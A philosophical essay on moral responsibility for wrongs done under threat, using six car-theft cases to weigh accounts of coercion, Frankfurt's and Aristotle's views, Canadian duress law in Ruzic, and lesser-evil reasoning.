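# Duress as an excuse: moral responsibility for wrongs done under threat

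## The stolen car: threats, justifications and excuses

A person acts under duress when they do wrong because someone else has made a serious threat. Duress is also the plea they offer afterwards, such as "I did it, but he would have killed my son." Courts accept the plea for many crimes, and most people accept it readily in ordinary life. It is harder to say why, because someone who gives in to a gunman usually knows what is happening, compares the alternatives and picks one, much as people do when they can fairly be blamed for their actions.

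Coercion is broader than duress and means getting someone to act by force or by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Thomas Aquinas held that a man dragged along by others does not act of his own will, but a man who acts from fear of violence still acts voluntarily. Four centuries later, Thomas Hobbes held that even a promise made out of fear binds the person who made it. If Aquinas was right about fear, a threatened person cannot plead that the act was involuntary, so a plea of duress needs some other ground.

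### Six drivers

Six cases of the same crime, each committed for a different reason, show what that ground would have to explain. In each case, someone drives away a parked car that they know belongs to a stranger.

| Case | Why the driver takes the car | Usual verdict | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | To sell it at a profit | To blame | Very little |
| (b) | A gunman will otherwise kill the driver's child | Not to blame, or much less | Whether taking the car was wrong at all, and why the blame falls away |
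| (c) | Somebody pays the driver a million | To blame | Whether so large a temptation lowers the blame a little |
| (d) | A stronger person forces the driver's hands | Not to blame | Whether the driver did anything that needs an excuse |
| (e) | A flood is rising and there is no other way out | Not to blame | Whether the driver has the same plea as in (b) |
| (f) | Someone will otherwise scratch the driver's own car | To blame | Whether this is coercion |

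Philosophers mostly start from the verdicts in the third column and argue about the fourth. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener takes it as common ground that a person coerced into damaging property is normally less blameworthy, or not blameworthy at all. Blame and excuses both come in degrees. The verdict on (b) also depends on what the gunman demands, since a threat that excuses stealing a car might not excuse killing someone.

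Cases (b) and (d) involve different kinds of coercion. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which determines how a person's body moves, from volitional coercion, which arranges the person's situation so that they must do a certain thing to avoid harm. The driver in (d) is physically coerced, like someone shoved to the floor, while the driver in (b) turns the key under volitional coercion. Most of the philosophical interest lies in (b), because the coerced person does something others could blame them for only in that case.

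The flood in (e) is a case of necessity, which is like duress except that the danger comes from circumstances rather than a threat. The two drivers may stand to lose exactly the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that gunmen, unlike floods, respond to incentives. If everyone excuses parents who give in, threatening parents becomes a more promising way to get cars stolen. That matters when deciding which standard a society should adopt, but it is hard to see how it could make the threatened parent more to blame than the one escaping the flood.

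### Wrong, one's own, and to blame

Someone defending the driver could argue that taking the car was not wrong, that it was not the driver's own act, or that the driver is not to blame for it. A justification is a plea that the act was permissible or right in the circumstances. An excuse is a plea that the act was wrong but that the person is not to blame for it, or is less to blame. An exemption is a plea that the person is not an appropriate target of blame at all, as with a small child who climbs in and releases the handbrake.

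In *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, the legal philosopher Duff explains justification and excuse in terms of reasons. There is normally good reason not to take other people's cars. An act is justified when something in the situation cancels or outweighs that reason. When a person has only an excuse, that reason remains conclusive, so they ought not to have taken the car, but something about them or their circumstances makes it unfair to condemn them. On this account, someone who pleads duress as an excuse accepts that they must answer for taking the car, but explains why they should not be blamed for it. A plea of insanity instead denies that the person was a responsible agent in the first place.

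Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both clear a person of blame, whereas diplomatic immunity does not. An ambassador who steals the car for profit may escape trial but still deserve the owner's contempt. Baron finds that people have had trouble agreeing on how justifications and excuses differ, and that ordinary speech is little help. In England the Criminal Damage Act 1971 forbids damaging property "without lawful excuse", and Duff observes that the phrase covers justifications too. Duff also discusses Baron's example of a parent who arrives late at a meeting and explains that they "couldn't get away" from their child's teacher. The parent could have left, but means that there was not good enough reason to. A driver who says "I couldn't refuse" may mean something similar.

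The driver in (b) may have a justification or an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants an excuse where a threat causes a total breakdown of the will, or where the person acts in ignorance or without intending the harm. But many people respond to threats deliberately and rationally, and for them it treats justification as the more likely plea. Duff leaves room for an intermediate case, in which a person acts calmly, intentionally and wrongly under a threat that nobody could fairly expect them to resist. The two positions partly reflect different ideas of what an excuse is. A clear-headed parent can have an excuse if excuses require only that condemnation would be unfair, but not if they require a loss of control or of knowledge.

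A related dispute is whether an excused act is ever wrong. P. F. Strawson and R. Jay Wallace held that an excuse shows the agent had no ill will or disregard for others, which undermines the impression that the agent did wrong. This account works well for accidents. If someone pushes you into a vase and it breaks, it would be odd to insist that you wronged its owner. Kelly argues in *What Is an Excuse?* that the account fails in other cases. An inmate who brutalises another inmate to avoid looking weak acts intentionally, shows disregard for the victim and has no justification, yet many people would blame that inmate less than someone who did the same for pleasure.

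Kelly gives a practical reason for separating the judgement that an act was wrong from the judgement that the person is to blame. Moral principles guide people best when they are general and fairly simple, and a principle that listed every exception for hard circumstances would be too complicated to follow. It is often better to leave the principle unchanged and soften the blame. The victim also has a claim to hear that what happened was wrong, whether or not the person who did it is to blame.

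This seems right about the inmate, but it does not settle (b), where a child's life is weighed against a car and the driver may well have done nothing wrong. If the car is instead carrying a patient to hospital who will die without it, the justification looks much weaker, but most people still sympathize with the parent. An account of duress as an excuse has to prove useful in cases like this one.

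The second of the three questions, whether the act was the driver's own, leads to the problem of free will. Philosophers mostly use "free will" to mean the control over one's actions needed to be responsible for them. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including our choices. Compatibilists hold that free will and responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. On either view, determinism alone cannot explain the difference between (a) and (b), because if it is true, the past fixed both the profiteer's choice and the parent's. An incompatibilist who thinks that determinism is false and that both drivers chose freely still has to explain what the gunman changed. Free-will sceptics, who think that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame, need some other reason for treating the drivers differently,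 if the two should be treated differently at all.

### What makes a proposal a threat

In (b) and in (c) another person puts a proposal to the driver, and the driver takes the car because of it. One proposal is a threat and the other is an offer. Modern work on the difference begins with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick asked what it is for one person to coerce another into not doing something, so in the car case the thing not done is refusing. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, and with the gunman and the driver put in, his answer is that the gunman coerces the driver if and only if:

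1. the gunman aims to keep the driver from refusing;
2. the gunman communicates a claim to the driver;
3. according to that claim, the gunman will respond to a refusal by killing the child, which makes refusing less desirable to the driver than complying;
4. the driver finds the claim credible;
5. the driver does not refuse;
6. part of the driver's reason for not refusing is to make the killing less likely.

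The fourth condition concerns what the driver believes, so a replica gun is enough if the driver thinks it is real. The sixth concerns motive. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity for the robber. This victim is not coerced, and neither is a driver who sees through the bluff but takes the car because he wants it. The threat need only be "part of" the reason, however, so a frightened parent who is also pleased to have the car still counts as coerced.

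The course handout *Coercion* (2026) sets out Nozick's fuller list, which adds two requirements. First, the person must know that the other has threatened them. Someone who stops at "One more step, and you are dead!" because they take it as a warning about a loose rock overhead is only being careful. Second, defiance must leave the person worse off than compliance would. If I say I will switch off my hearing aid if you say another word, you may well stop talking, but you would lose only a listener by going on.

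Two features of the analysis remain controversial. First, it excludes direct force, and therefore case (d), although some political philosophers regard imprisonment as the central example of coercion. Second, it counts a threat as coercion only if the threat succeeds, so a gunman whom the driver defies has not coerced anyone. Critics object that the gunman does the same thing whether or not the driver gives in. This second dispute hardly matters for questions about blame, because a driver who refuses does not take the car.

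A more serious problem is that Nozick's conditions on the coercer may well fit hard bargaining, which most people would not call coercion. Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, imagines the owner of a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* and a buyer whose life will be incomplete without it. The owner asks an exorbitant price and "threatens" to keep the book otherwise. Read literally, the six conditions above also fit the bribe in (c) as well as the threat with the gun, because the briber wants the driver not to refuse and makes refusal less attractive by withholding the million if he does.

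Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how it compares with a baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. If not, it is an offer. In (b), the outcome the driver likes less is the child's death. Children do not normally die when their parents refuse to steal a car, so the proposal is a threat. In (c), the outcome the driver likes less is receiving no money. Strangers do not normally give money, so the proposal is an offer. A criminal who promises a million for compliance and a bullet for refusal is making a threat by this test, because the less-liked outcome is the bullet, which is worse than the baseline.

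### Whose normal?

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick showed that these can differ. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if we compare it with what the slave can expect, since it is an improvement, but a threat if we compare it with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nearly everyone thinks that the owner coerces the slave.

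Suppose that a militia burns down a house every night on the street where the car is parked, and that tonight it plans to burn the driver's house with the family inside. The commander says the militia will spare the house if the driver steals the car. On the predictive baseline, this is an offer rather than a threat. Yet it is very hard to believe that this driver has a worse plea than the driver in (b) merely because the militia's violence had become routine.

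Nozick's own solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines diverge, and proposed using them in every case. That goes too far, because it would imply that coercion is almost everywhere. Workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and customers would like free electricity, but an employer who says that shirkers will lose their jobs is not coercing anyone in the sense that matters here.

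Accounts that use a moral baseline are called moralised. On these views, one must judge what people owe each other before one can say whether a proposal coerces. Non-moralised accounts define coercion by facts that need no such judgement, such as what would otherwise have happened, how much pressure the recipient feels or how much power one party has over the other. The best-known moralised account, from Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, applies two tests. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer threatens to respond to a refusal by making the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to yield.

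The second test depends on what the coercer demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but they would still have a reasonable alternative to committing murder. In two examples from Kiener that are close to the car cases, a person may be entitled to damage a car to save their own arm, but not to kill someone to save their flowers.

Wertheimer's tests sort the six drivers fairly well. The gunman's proposal in (b) passes both. The threat to scratch the car in (f) is wrongful, but it fails the second test because the driver has a reasonable alternative in putting up with the scratch. The bribe in (c) fails the first test. Paying for a theft is wrong, but a driver who refuses the money keeps everything they had a right to. Case (e) contains no proposal, so the tests do not apply, yet the driver seems to have as good a plea as in (b). So whatever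 a wrongful threat contributes to coercion, a person can escape blame for taking the car without having been threatened.

The moral baseline can also be hard to find. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout, takes an example from the discussion of Wertheimer in which someone comes across a drowning man and proposes to save him for ten thousand dollars. This is an offer by the predictive test, since the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral test if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him. Wertheimer also considered a third test, how the proposal seems to the person who receives it, and did not think any one test was right for every purpose.

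Defenders of moralised accounts point out that they match the common judgement that "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive but "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Opponents cite the police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", who is acting within their rights but is surely coercing someone. Moralised accounts also risk circularity when used to explain duress. If "coerced" already means that the person was entitled to yield, then saying that the driver is blameless because the gunman coerced them explains nothing. The explanation has to come from whatever entitled the driver to yield. Non-moralised accounts avoid this circularity, but their defenders often admit, as Kiener reports, that these accounts cannot directly explain why coercion removes blame. They too may need a judgement about whether the threatened harm was bad enough.

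The choice between the two kinds of account matters less for judging the driver, then, than the size of the literature suggests. Some theorists have given up on a single concept of coercion. Wertheimer himself held that the facts that invalidate a confession may not be enough to relieve someone of responsibility for a crime. In Kiener's example, a threat to break a window can be coercion in the sense of wrongful interference without being the kind that reduces blame for a killing. So the dispute over (f) looks largely verbal. The person who threatens to scratch the car wrongs the driver, but the driver is still to blame for stealing a car.

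### The trouble with the bribe

One explanation of (b) is that the gunman put the driver under enormous pressure. Joel Feinberg's 1986 account of coercion is similar. On his account, whether someone is coerced depends on how harmful they consider the alternatives and how much pressure they feel, not on whether the proposal was wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two awkward results. Someone terrified of being patted on the back would count as coerced by the threat of a pat, and a sufficiently tempting offer would coerce just as a threat does. People have done dreadful things for fame, wealth or love, and few of us would excuse them because the prize was so large.

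Suppose the driver in (c) is in debt, has lain awake for a week thinking about the million, and would have resisted a threat of a beating. The money moved this driver more strongly than many threats would have. The driver is still to blame for taking the car, though perhaps a little less than someone who took it for a hundred.

The baseline gives a better answer than stipulating that pressure excuses only when it comes from a threat. The stipulation gets the verdicts right, but if pressure is what excuses, its source should not matter. Measured against the baseline, a driver who defies the gunman loses a child, while one who turns down the bribe still has everything they had that morning. Loss alone does not excuse, though, since the driver in (f) also stands to lose something. The loss must be grave, at least compared with the wrong that would avert it.

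Offers are harder to assess when a life depends on them. In an example of Feinberg's, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child if and only if she has sex with him. In a variant, he demands that she steal a car instead. The child was already dying and the millionaire did not cause the illness, so by the predictive baseline this is an offer, like (c). It still seems to reduce blame. Kelly expects many people to agree that someone who steals because they are desperate for money to treat a sick child is less blameworthy than someone who steals for fun. A life is at stake in the cases of the dying child, the rising flood and the gunman, but not in the case of the million, and not all three involve a threat. The line between threats and offers may therefore be the wrong place to look for the excuse, even if it serves well to define coercion.

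Any theory that clears the driver in (b) has to be tested on the driver in (c). If the parent is cleared because they chose the lesser evil, the theory may also clear a driver who plans to give the million to a children's hospital. If the parent is cleared because they could not refuse, the bribe is an even harder problem. Harry Frankfurt thought that a threat removes responsibility only when it arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that it will move the victim whether or not they think it reasonable to give in. Greed can presumably move some people in the same way, and on Frankfurt's view they would then have the same excuse as the parent.

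## Whether the threatened person was unable to refuse

Frankfurt's idea that a threat can arouse a desire its victim cannot resist is a modern version of the oldest explanation of duress. In this view, the parent in (b) is not to blame because the threat overcame their will, so taking the car was not fully voluntary. This fits the way people talk ("I had no choice"), and it makes (b) a milder form of (d), where a stronger person moves the driver's hands.

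### Aristotle's mixed actions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ties praise and blame to voluntary acts and reserves pardon, and sometimes pity, for involuntary ones. An act is compulsory when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it, as when the wind or a group of men carries somebody off. The driver in (d) fits this description. Aristotle then considers a tyrant who holds someone's parents and children and will kill them unless that person does something shameful, which is very nearly case (b). He pairs this example with a man who throws his goods overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew.

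Aristotle calls acts done from fear of something worse "mixed" but more like voluntary ones. Nobody would throw goods into the sea for its own sake, so in the abstract the act is perhaps involuntary. But people act at a particular moment, and a man who throws his cargo overboard in a storm chooses at that moment to lighten the ship. What moves his limbs is in him, so he has the power to do it or not. On this view, someone who does wrong because a tyrant threatens him could also have refused.

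Aristotle says that people sometimes earn praise for enduring disgrace to secure some great result, and blame for enduring it for a trifle. Sometimes we pardon a person who does wrong under pressure that is, in the Standard Ebooks translation, "too strong for human nature and which no one could bear". But he thinks a person should die in agony rather than commit certain acts. He finds absurd the circumstances that supposedly compel Alcmaeon to kill his mother in a play by Euripides.

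Only the pardon sounds like a claim about inability, and it may not be one. Reed (2021), in *Overstraining Human Nature*, argues that in at least some of these cases the person does wrong voluntarily although a right act is available. On Reed's reading, a rare person could perform the right act by identifying with the divine part of the soul. If so, "no one" means no ordinary human being, and Aristotle is pardoning people for not being extraordinary. The pardon would then rest on a judgement about what to expect of people, and it could apply to someone whose will did not give way.

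In the same chapter, Aristotle gives an early answer to the bribe in (c). He denies that pleasant things compel us merely because they lie outside us, since everyone does everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble, and every act would then be compulsory. He adds that acting under compulsion is painful, whereas acting for pleasure is not. The first argument is good, but it works almost as well against threats, because if an attractive prospect does not compel the person it moves, it is unclear why a frightening one should. The second is weaker, since a debtor who has lain awake over the million may hate every minute of the theft. Aristotle also does not seem to have confined the excuse to fear. Echeñique (2023), in *Aristotle on Compulsive Affections and the Natural Capacity to Withstand*, points to numerous passages in which Aristotle treats some desires, as well as emotions,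 as too strong for our nature and the resulting acts as excusable.

Aquinas adopts the example of the sailor who throws his cargo overboard in a storm, and reaches the same verdict. In *Whether fear causes involuntariness simply*, an article of the *Summa Theologica*, he argues that an act done from fear is voluntary without qualification, and involuntary only when we think of it apart from its circumstances. His reason is that people act here and now, and in the storm the sailor wants the cargo gone. He is answering the objection that such an act is involuntary in itself, and voluntary only on the condition that it averts the feared evil. Force is different, he explains, because the will of someone who is forced does nothing, whereas someone who acts from fear wills the act, though for the sake of something else. People will many things in this way, as when a patient who dislikes drilling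 goes to the dentist voluntarily.

Hobbes seems to have agreed, since he held frightened people to their promises. He could hardly have done otherwise, because on his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people keep their agreements only if they fear a coercive power. Neither he nor Aquinas has to blame the parent, though. Hobbes excused people who break the law in terror of death, partly because punishment could not deter them. But if he and Aquinas are right about fear, the excuse can't be that the person acted involuntarily.

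### A desire one cannot resist

Frankfurt tried to save the older view by requiring much more than fear. His essay *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1988, first published in 1973) begins with a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may throw out the confession as coerced, but the accomplices it compromises may think he made a reprehensible choice and should have taken the beating. So "coerced" does not always mean that a person bears no responsibility, and Frankfurt asks what must be true when it does.

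Frankfurt starts with a test for threats, which the 2026 course handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* sets out. Nozick's baseline, the normal course of events, fails because a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off without threatening them. Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened had the proposer not intervened. Withholding a benefit can also be a threat if the other person badly needs it, cannot readily get it elsewhere and faces an improper price. By this test, a dealer who will supply an addict only if the addict beats somebody up is making a threat. A millionaire who will pay for a dying child's treatment only if the mother steals a car seems to be making one too.

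For Frankfurt, a threat and a good reason to comply are still not enough to remove responsibility. Someone who gives up a wallet because that is more sensible than taking a beating has made a choice, and he holds them responsible for it. He calls this "duress" and contrasts it with coercion proper, where the victim has no alternative. Coercion proper requires that the victim be unable to stop their desire to avoid the penalty from determining what they do, whether or not they think they should act on it. His example is a person with a pathological terror of bees who, when threatened with a sting, does what the threatener demands while recognising that it would be more reasonable to put up with the sting.

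The desire must also be one that the victim does not want to act on. This condition rests on a theory that Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed, which *Autonomy, Duress, and Coercion* (2003) calls "hierarchical". On this theory, people have desires about their desires, and a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if they want it to move them. A smoker who craves a cigarette but does not want to act on the craving is not autonomous in lighting one. The terror of bees is likewise inside the victim but not, in this sense, the victim's own, and the threatener uses it to control the victim's will.

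On this account, offers can coerce too. Frankfurt imagines a man who would like to be famous, does not want that preference to drive him, and cannot turn down an offer of fame despite his best efforts. The source of the danger makes no difference. One traveller takes the right fork in a road because somebody on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left. Another takes it because he sees that a natural avalanche is about to fall on the left. Frankfurt finds no basis for calling either man freer than the other, so the gunman in (b) and the flood in (e) count the same.

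He can also consider the bribed driver's attitude to his greed, not just how strong it is. A driver who despises his greed and loses to it has an excuse, but one who is content to be greedy acts on his own will, even if he could not have held out. It is odd to excuse only one of two people who stole the same car for the same million, though perhaps no odder than thinking better of a reluctant addict than of a willing one.

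The case of the parent is a more serious difficulty, because the parent acts from love for the child, and hardly any parent would want another desire to override that love. If coercion requires the desire to be alien, then the threat to the child does not coerce the parent, however irresistible it is, and the account excludes the clearest case of duress. Frankfurt could reply that the parent objects to having to act on this love by stealing, but the person who hands over the wallet also objects to having to do that, and Frankfurt counts that person as responsible.

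The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few besides Frankfurt have held that a threat coerces someone only if it overpowers their will. Frankfurt required this because he thought nothing less would remove the person's responsibility, having argued in 1969 that merely lacking an alternative does not.

### Moral involuntariness in Canadian law

Canada's Supreme Court has made a looser version of the same idea part of constitutional law. In *Perka* (1984), a case about necessity, Justice Dickson imagined a lost alpinist who breaks into a mountain cabin to avoid freezing to death. The alpinist could choose to freeze, but Dickson thought this was not a true choice, because normal human instincts compel the break-in. In *Ruzic* (2001), the Court made the idea a general principle.

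Marijana Ruzic lived in Belgrade with her mother. In 1994 a man she believed had been a paid assassin began to threaten her. Over about two months he learned more and more about her life, and Klineberg (2002) adds that he burned her with a cigarette lighter and stuck her with a needle. One day he told her to pack a bag and come to a hotel, where he strapped three packages of heroin to her body, gave her a false passport and ordered her to go to Toronto. She refused until he threatened her mother. Customs officers found the drugs. Canada's Criminal Code allowed a defence of duress only if the threat was of immediate death or injury and the person making it was present during the crime. Ruzic's case met neither condition.

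The Court struck out both requirements. It held that the state may punish only morally voluntary acts, and that a person acts involuntarily in this sense when danger leaves them no "realistic choice whether to break the law". Justice LeBel, writing for a unanimous Court, did not mean this literally, since he granted that people under duress could instead let the threatener kill or injure them. He also did not say that such people are always blameless. The Court thought blamelessness too vague and far-reaching an idea to build defences on.

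Berger, in *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism* (2006), would have let Ruzic use the defence but rejects this reasoning, partly because the theory does not match the rules. Canadian courts accept duress only if the accused had no reasonable alternative and did no harm out of proportion to the harm threatened. Neither requirement follows from the idea of an overborne will. Berger imagines that Mary steals a car because someone threatens to keep pinching her, and that her fear of pinching overwhelms her. Her will has given way completely, yet she fails the test of proportion. The driver in (f), who steals a car to save their own from a scratch, would also fail it, even if they panicked.

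Berger also argues that the word "realistic" hides a judgement about values. We might not excuse a man who commits a robbery because someone threatens his goldfish, but we would surely excuse a mother who steals to protect her daughter. We would condemn the same mother if she harmed her daughter to protect herself, though she might be just as frightened. The difference is whether the emotion is a fitting reason for the act. When courts talk only about the strength of emotions, they never have to defend such judgements, and some are indefensible. Berger's example is *Fraser* (1980), a case about the related defence of provocation. A taxi driver had beaten a man to death after an alleged sexual advance, and the defence was that "homosexual panic" had made him lose self-control. Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and told the judge to consider whether an ordinary person would have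 lost control, without asking whether the law should tolerate that reaction to a gay man.

A defender of the doctrine can answer that calling a choice "realistic" was always a moral judgement. George Fletcher, the legal theorist on whom the Court drew, concedes that it takes a moral judgement to say how much pressure people should resist. But if Ruzic had no realistic choice because nobody could fairly ask her to sacrifice her mother, then she is excused because the demand would be unfair, and saying that her will was constrained adds nothing to the explanation. Klineberg reaches much the same view, that people in Ruzic's position can choose, with difficulty, and that the excuse depends on the value of what they choose.

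### The calm teller

Suppose that a robber threatens to shoot a bank teller unless she gives him the code to the safe. She stays calm throughout. She decides that the police would come too late if she set off the silent alarm, and that the robber would discover a false code while still in the room, so she gives him the right one.

Hardly anyone would blame the teller for giving up the code, yet she could have refused. If the robber had told her to strangle the customer at the next window, she might well have said no, even with the same gun pointing at her and the same wish to live. So her fear would not have made her do whatever he asked. Suppose a colleague, too terrified to refuse, gives up a second code. It is hard to believe that the colleague has a better excuse than the first teller just because the first teller stayed calm, but that would follow if inability were what excuses.

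Frankfurt would call the calm teller responsible. He could add that she did the sensible thing and so is not to blame. This verdict may be correct, but it does not depend on whether she was able to refuse.

Morse, in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), describes a starker case, in which a gunslinger will kill you unless you kill somebody else. You may feel "entirely cool and unafraid" as you decide to live, and your will works, since it produces the behaviour that saves you. One person dies either way, so you cannot plead that you chose the lesser evil. Any plea you have must be an excuse, and it does not rest on a failure of the will. Morse admits that it is highly controversial whether duress should ever excuse killing, but he takes the controversy as further evidence that the issue is moral, because if it were psychological there would be no reason to treat homicide differently.

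Morse had earlier proposed a test of compulsion that balanced pleasure against pain, but he replaced it with three moral conditions. The person must face an unjustifiable threat to make them worse off, the wrong must be an excusable alternative in the circumstances, and the person must not have been responsible for getting into the situation. Morse concedes that the second condition nearly restates the question. But it correctly denies you an excuse for killing when the gunslinger threatens only to break your arm, however frightened you are.

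Morse argues that excusing a coward who really cannot face a broken arm would undermine just blame. He adds that nobody can measure the ability to resist, so we cannot tell an irresistible impulse from one that the person merely did not resist. This difficulty is a strong reason for courts to be careful, but it does not show that such cowards do not exist. If we somehow knew that a particular person could not have held out, it would seem unfair to blame them for failing to. Inability may well be enough for an excuse, but it is not required, since the calm teller is excused despite being able to refuse.

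### Panic

A third teller's mind goes blank when she sees the gun. She does not think of the alarm, and hears herself reciting the code. The old explanation, that the threatened person was unable to refuse, fits this case best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excuses such a breakdown but adds that we may still ask how the person became so vulnerable. Morse would instead call this a failure of rationality, because the threat has stopped her from thinking but has not made her will any more defective.

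On either description, panic explains verdicts that the moral tests cannot. If the third teller had blurted out something far more damaging than the robber's threat could justify, she could not be criticised for misjudging proportion, because she would have made no judgement about it. A trivial threat can cause the same panic in someone with a phobia, and so can a false alarm when no one has made a threat.

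But panic is usually brief, and much of what people do under duress takes planning. Ruzic packed a bag, went to a hotel and travelled to another continent with heroin under her clothes. She was deeply afraid throughout, but someone who had lost the ability to deliberate could not have managed the journey.

### Caused and compelled

Morse denies that behaviour is compelled just because it is caused. If he is right, the calm teller may have had a real choice even if her wish to live has causes in her brain and upbringing and, given those causes, she was bound to comply. He thinks the step from "caused" to "compelled" is one of two bad arguments behind the fundamental error of forensic psychiatry, which is to believe that behaviour is at least partly excused if it has a cause. When a writer switches on a lamp because the light is fading, the dusk causes her to do it, but nothing compels her,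 since she could sit in the dark. If causes alone excused, everyone would have an excuse for everything, including the driver who stole the car for profit. A free-will sceptic may accept that conclusion, but still cannot use causes to distinguish the teller from the thief, because both their acts were caused.

The same question arises with psychiatric compulsions, which the philosopher Carl Elliott has modelled on duress. On such a model, the person still has a will and faces a choice between acting and enduring something dreadful, much as the parent does in (b), except that the threat comes from their own mounting distress.

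Morse tries out the same analogy. A man who compulsively washes his hands walks out to wash when the urge peaks, though his wife is telling him something terribly important to her. A charitable spouse would excuse him. But if she were choking and would die without his help, he would have to bear the distress and stay. The urge may be equally strong in both cases, so its strength cannot explain why he is excused only in the first. When someone acts on a desire purely for pleasure, Morse finds no threat and therefore no compulsion, however strong the desire.

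In the end Morse doubts that the analogy covers many real patients, because most of those who seem unable to control themselves also have irrational beliefs or perceptions, which excuse them without any appeal to duress. For the rare patient who has neither, though, the analogy creates a problem for the oldest explanation of duress. If we excuse the hand-washer because he is like someone with a gun to their head, it would be circular to explain the threatened person's excuse by comparing them to the hand-washer.

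## Whether yielding was the lesser evil, and what follows if it was

The calm teller weighed the contents of the safe against her life and gave up the code. Perhaps nobody blames her because she did the right thing. On this view, many people who yield to threats do nothing wrong and so need no excuse, since the harm they avoid outweighs the harm they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the lesser-evil principle. The principle justifies injuring another person to avoid being killed, but not killing someone to avoid an injury.

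American law applies the same idea well beyond threats. In *Excuse*, an encyclopedia entry on duress, Katz cites the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute. The Code justifies an act if the person believes it is necessary to avoid some harm, and if that harm is greater than the one the law against the act is meant to prevent.

### The sums

Whether the driver in (b) chose the lesser evil depends partly on how likely each harm is. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the gunman will kill the child if the driver refuses, and a 5 per cent chance even if the driver obeys. Yielding then lowers the risk of death by 75 percentage points, or 0.75 expected deaths. In general, if *p* is the chance of death after a refusal and *q* the chance after compliance, yielding avoids *p* − *q* expected deaths. Yielding is the lesser evil if this reduction outweighs the harm it does to other people.

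Comparing a car with a life requires putting a monetary value on the life, but any reasonable value makes yielding the lesser evil here. If a life counts for ten million dollars, yielding avoids an expected loss of $7.5 million at the cost of a $20,000 car. The expected losses would be equal if taking the car lowered the risk of death by only one in 500. In (f), yielding is the greater evil, because the driver takes a $20,000 car to prevent perhaps $500 of damage to paintwork.

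Suppose a stranger's child is asleep on the back seat. A driver who has time to lift the child out must do so, because the lesser evil has to be the least bad of all the options, not just better than refusing. If there is no time, driving off exposes the sleeping child to some risk of death, from a crash or from the gunman. If that risk is 5 per cent, driving off is clearly the lesser evil when the risks are compared. At 40 per cent it still is, though many people would be horrified. Driving off stops being the lesser evil only when the risk reaches about 75 per cent, which is how much yielding reduces the risk to the driver's own child.

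Finally, suppose the gunman tells the driver to run over a stranger. Yielding kills one person for certain and saves three quarters of a life in expectation, so it is the greater evil. Even if the gunman always did exactly what he said, yielding would take one life to save one, and the rule requires the avoided harm to be greater. But if he holds two children instead of one, yielding saves more lives in expectation than it takes, so killing the stranger is the lesser evil.

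| What the gunman demands | Expected deaths avoided by yielding | Expected harm to others | Lesser evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an empty car | 0.75 | A $20,000 car | Yielding |
| Taking a car with a sleeping child in it, at a 5% risk to that child | 0.75 | 0.05 deaths and the car | Yielding |
| The same, at an 80% risk | 0.75 | 0.80 deaths and the car | Refusing |
| Killing a stranger to save one child | 0.75 | 1 death | Refusing |
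| Killing a stranger to save two children | 1.5 | 1 death | Yielding |

This comparison should leave out any harm that would happen whether or not the person yields. If the gunman has an accomplice who will take the car whatever the driver does, the owner is no worse off if the driver yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bouncer who can remove a patron from a bar whether or not she cooperates. She may walk out when he threatens to carry her, because staying would achieve nothing.

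### The kidney

The last row of the table is hard to accept, and a simpler case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to the same problem. We do not let anyone forcibly take a spare kidney from one person to save another's life, even though the donor would lose some health and run a small risk of dying, while the patient would otherwise certainly die. The balance of harms is much better here than in driving off with the sleeping child at a 5 per cent risk. So doing the smaller harm is not enough to make an act permissible.

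The bribe raises a similar problem. A driver who is paid a million to take the car and gives the money to a children's hospital has chosen the lesser evil if the money saves even one child. One could add conditions to the principle to exclude such cases, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any widely accepted version would cover them all.

A possible repair is to consider what the victim would have been obliged to give if there had been time to ask. An owner who knew about the gunman and still refused to hand over the keys would be acting very badly, so the parent who takes the empty car takes only what the owner would have been wrong to withhold. But nobody owes a stranger a kidney or their own life, however badly the stranger needs it. Nor does the owner owe the car to every good cause that could use the proceeds, since they would soon have nothing left.

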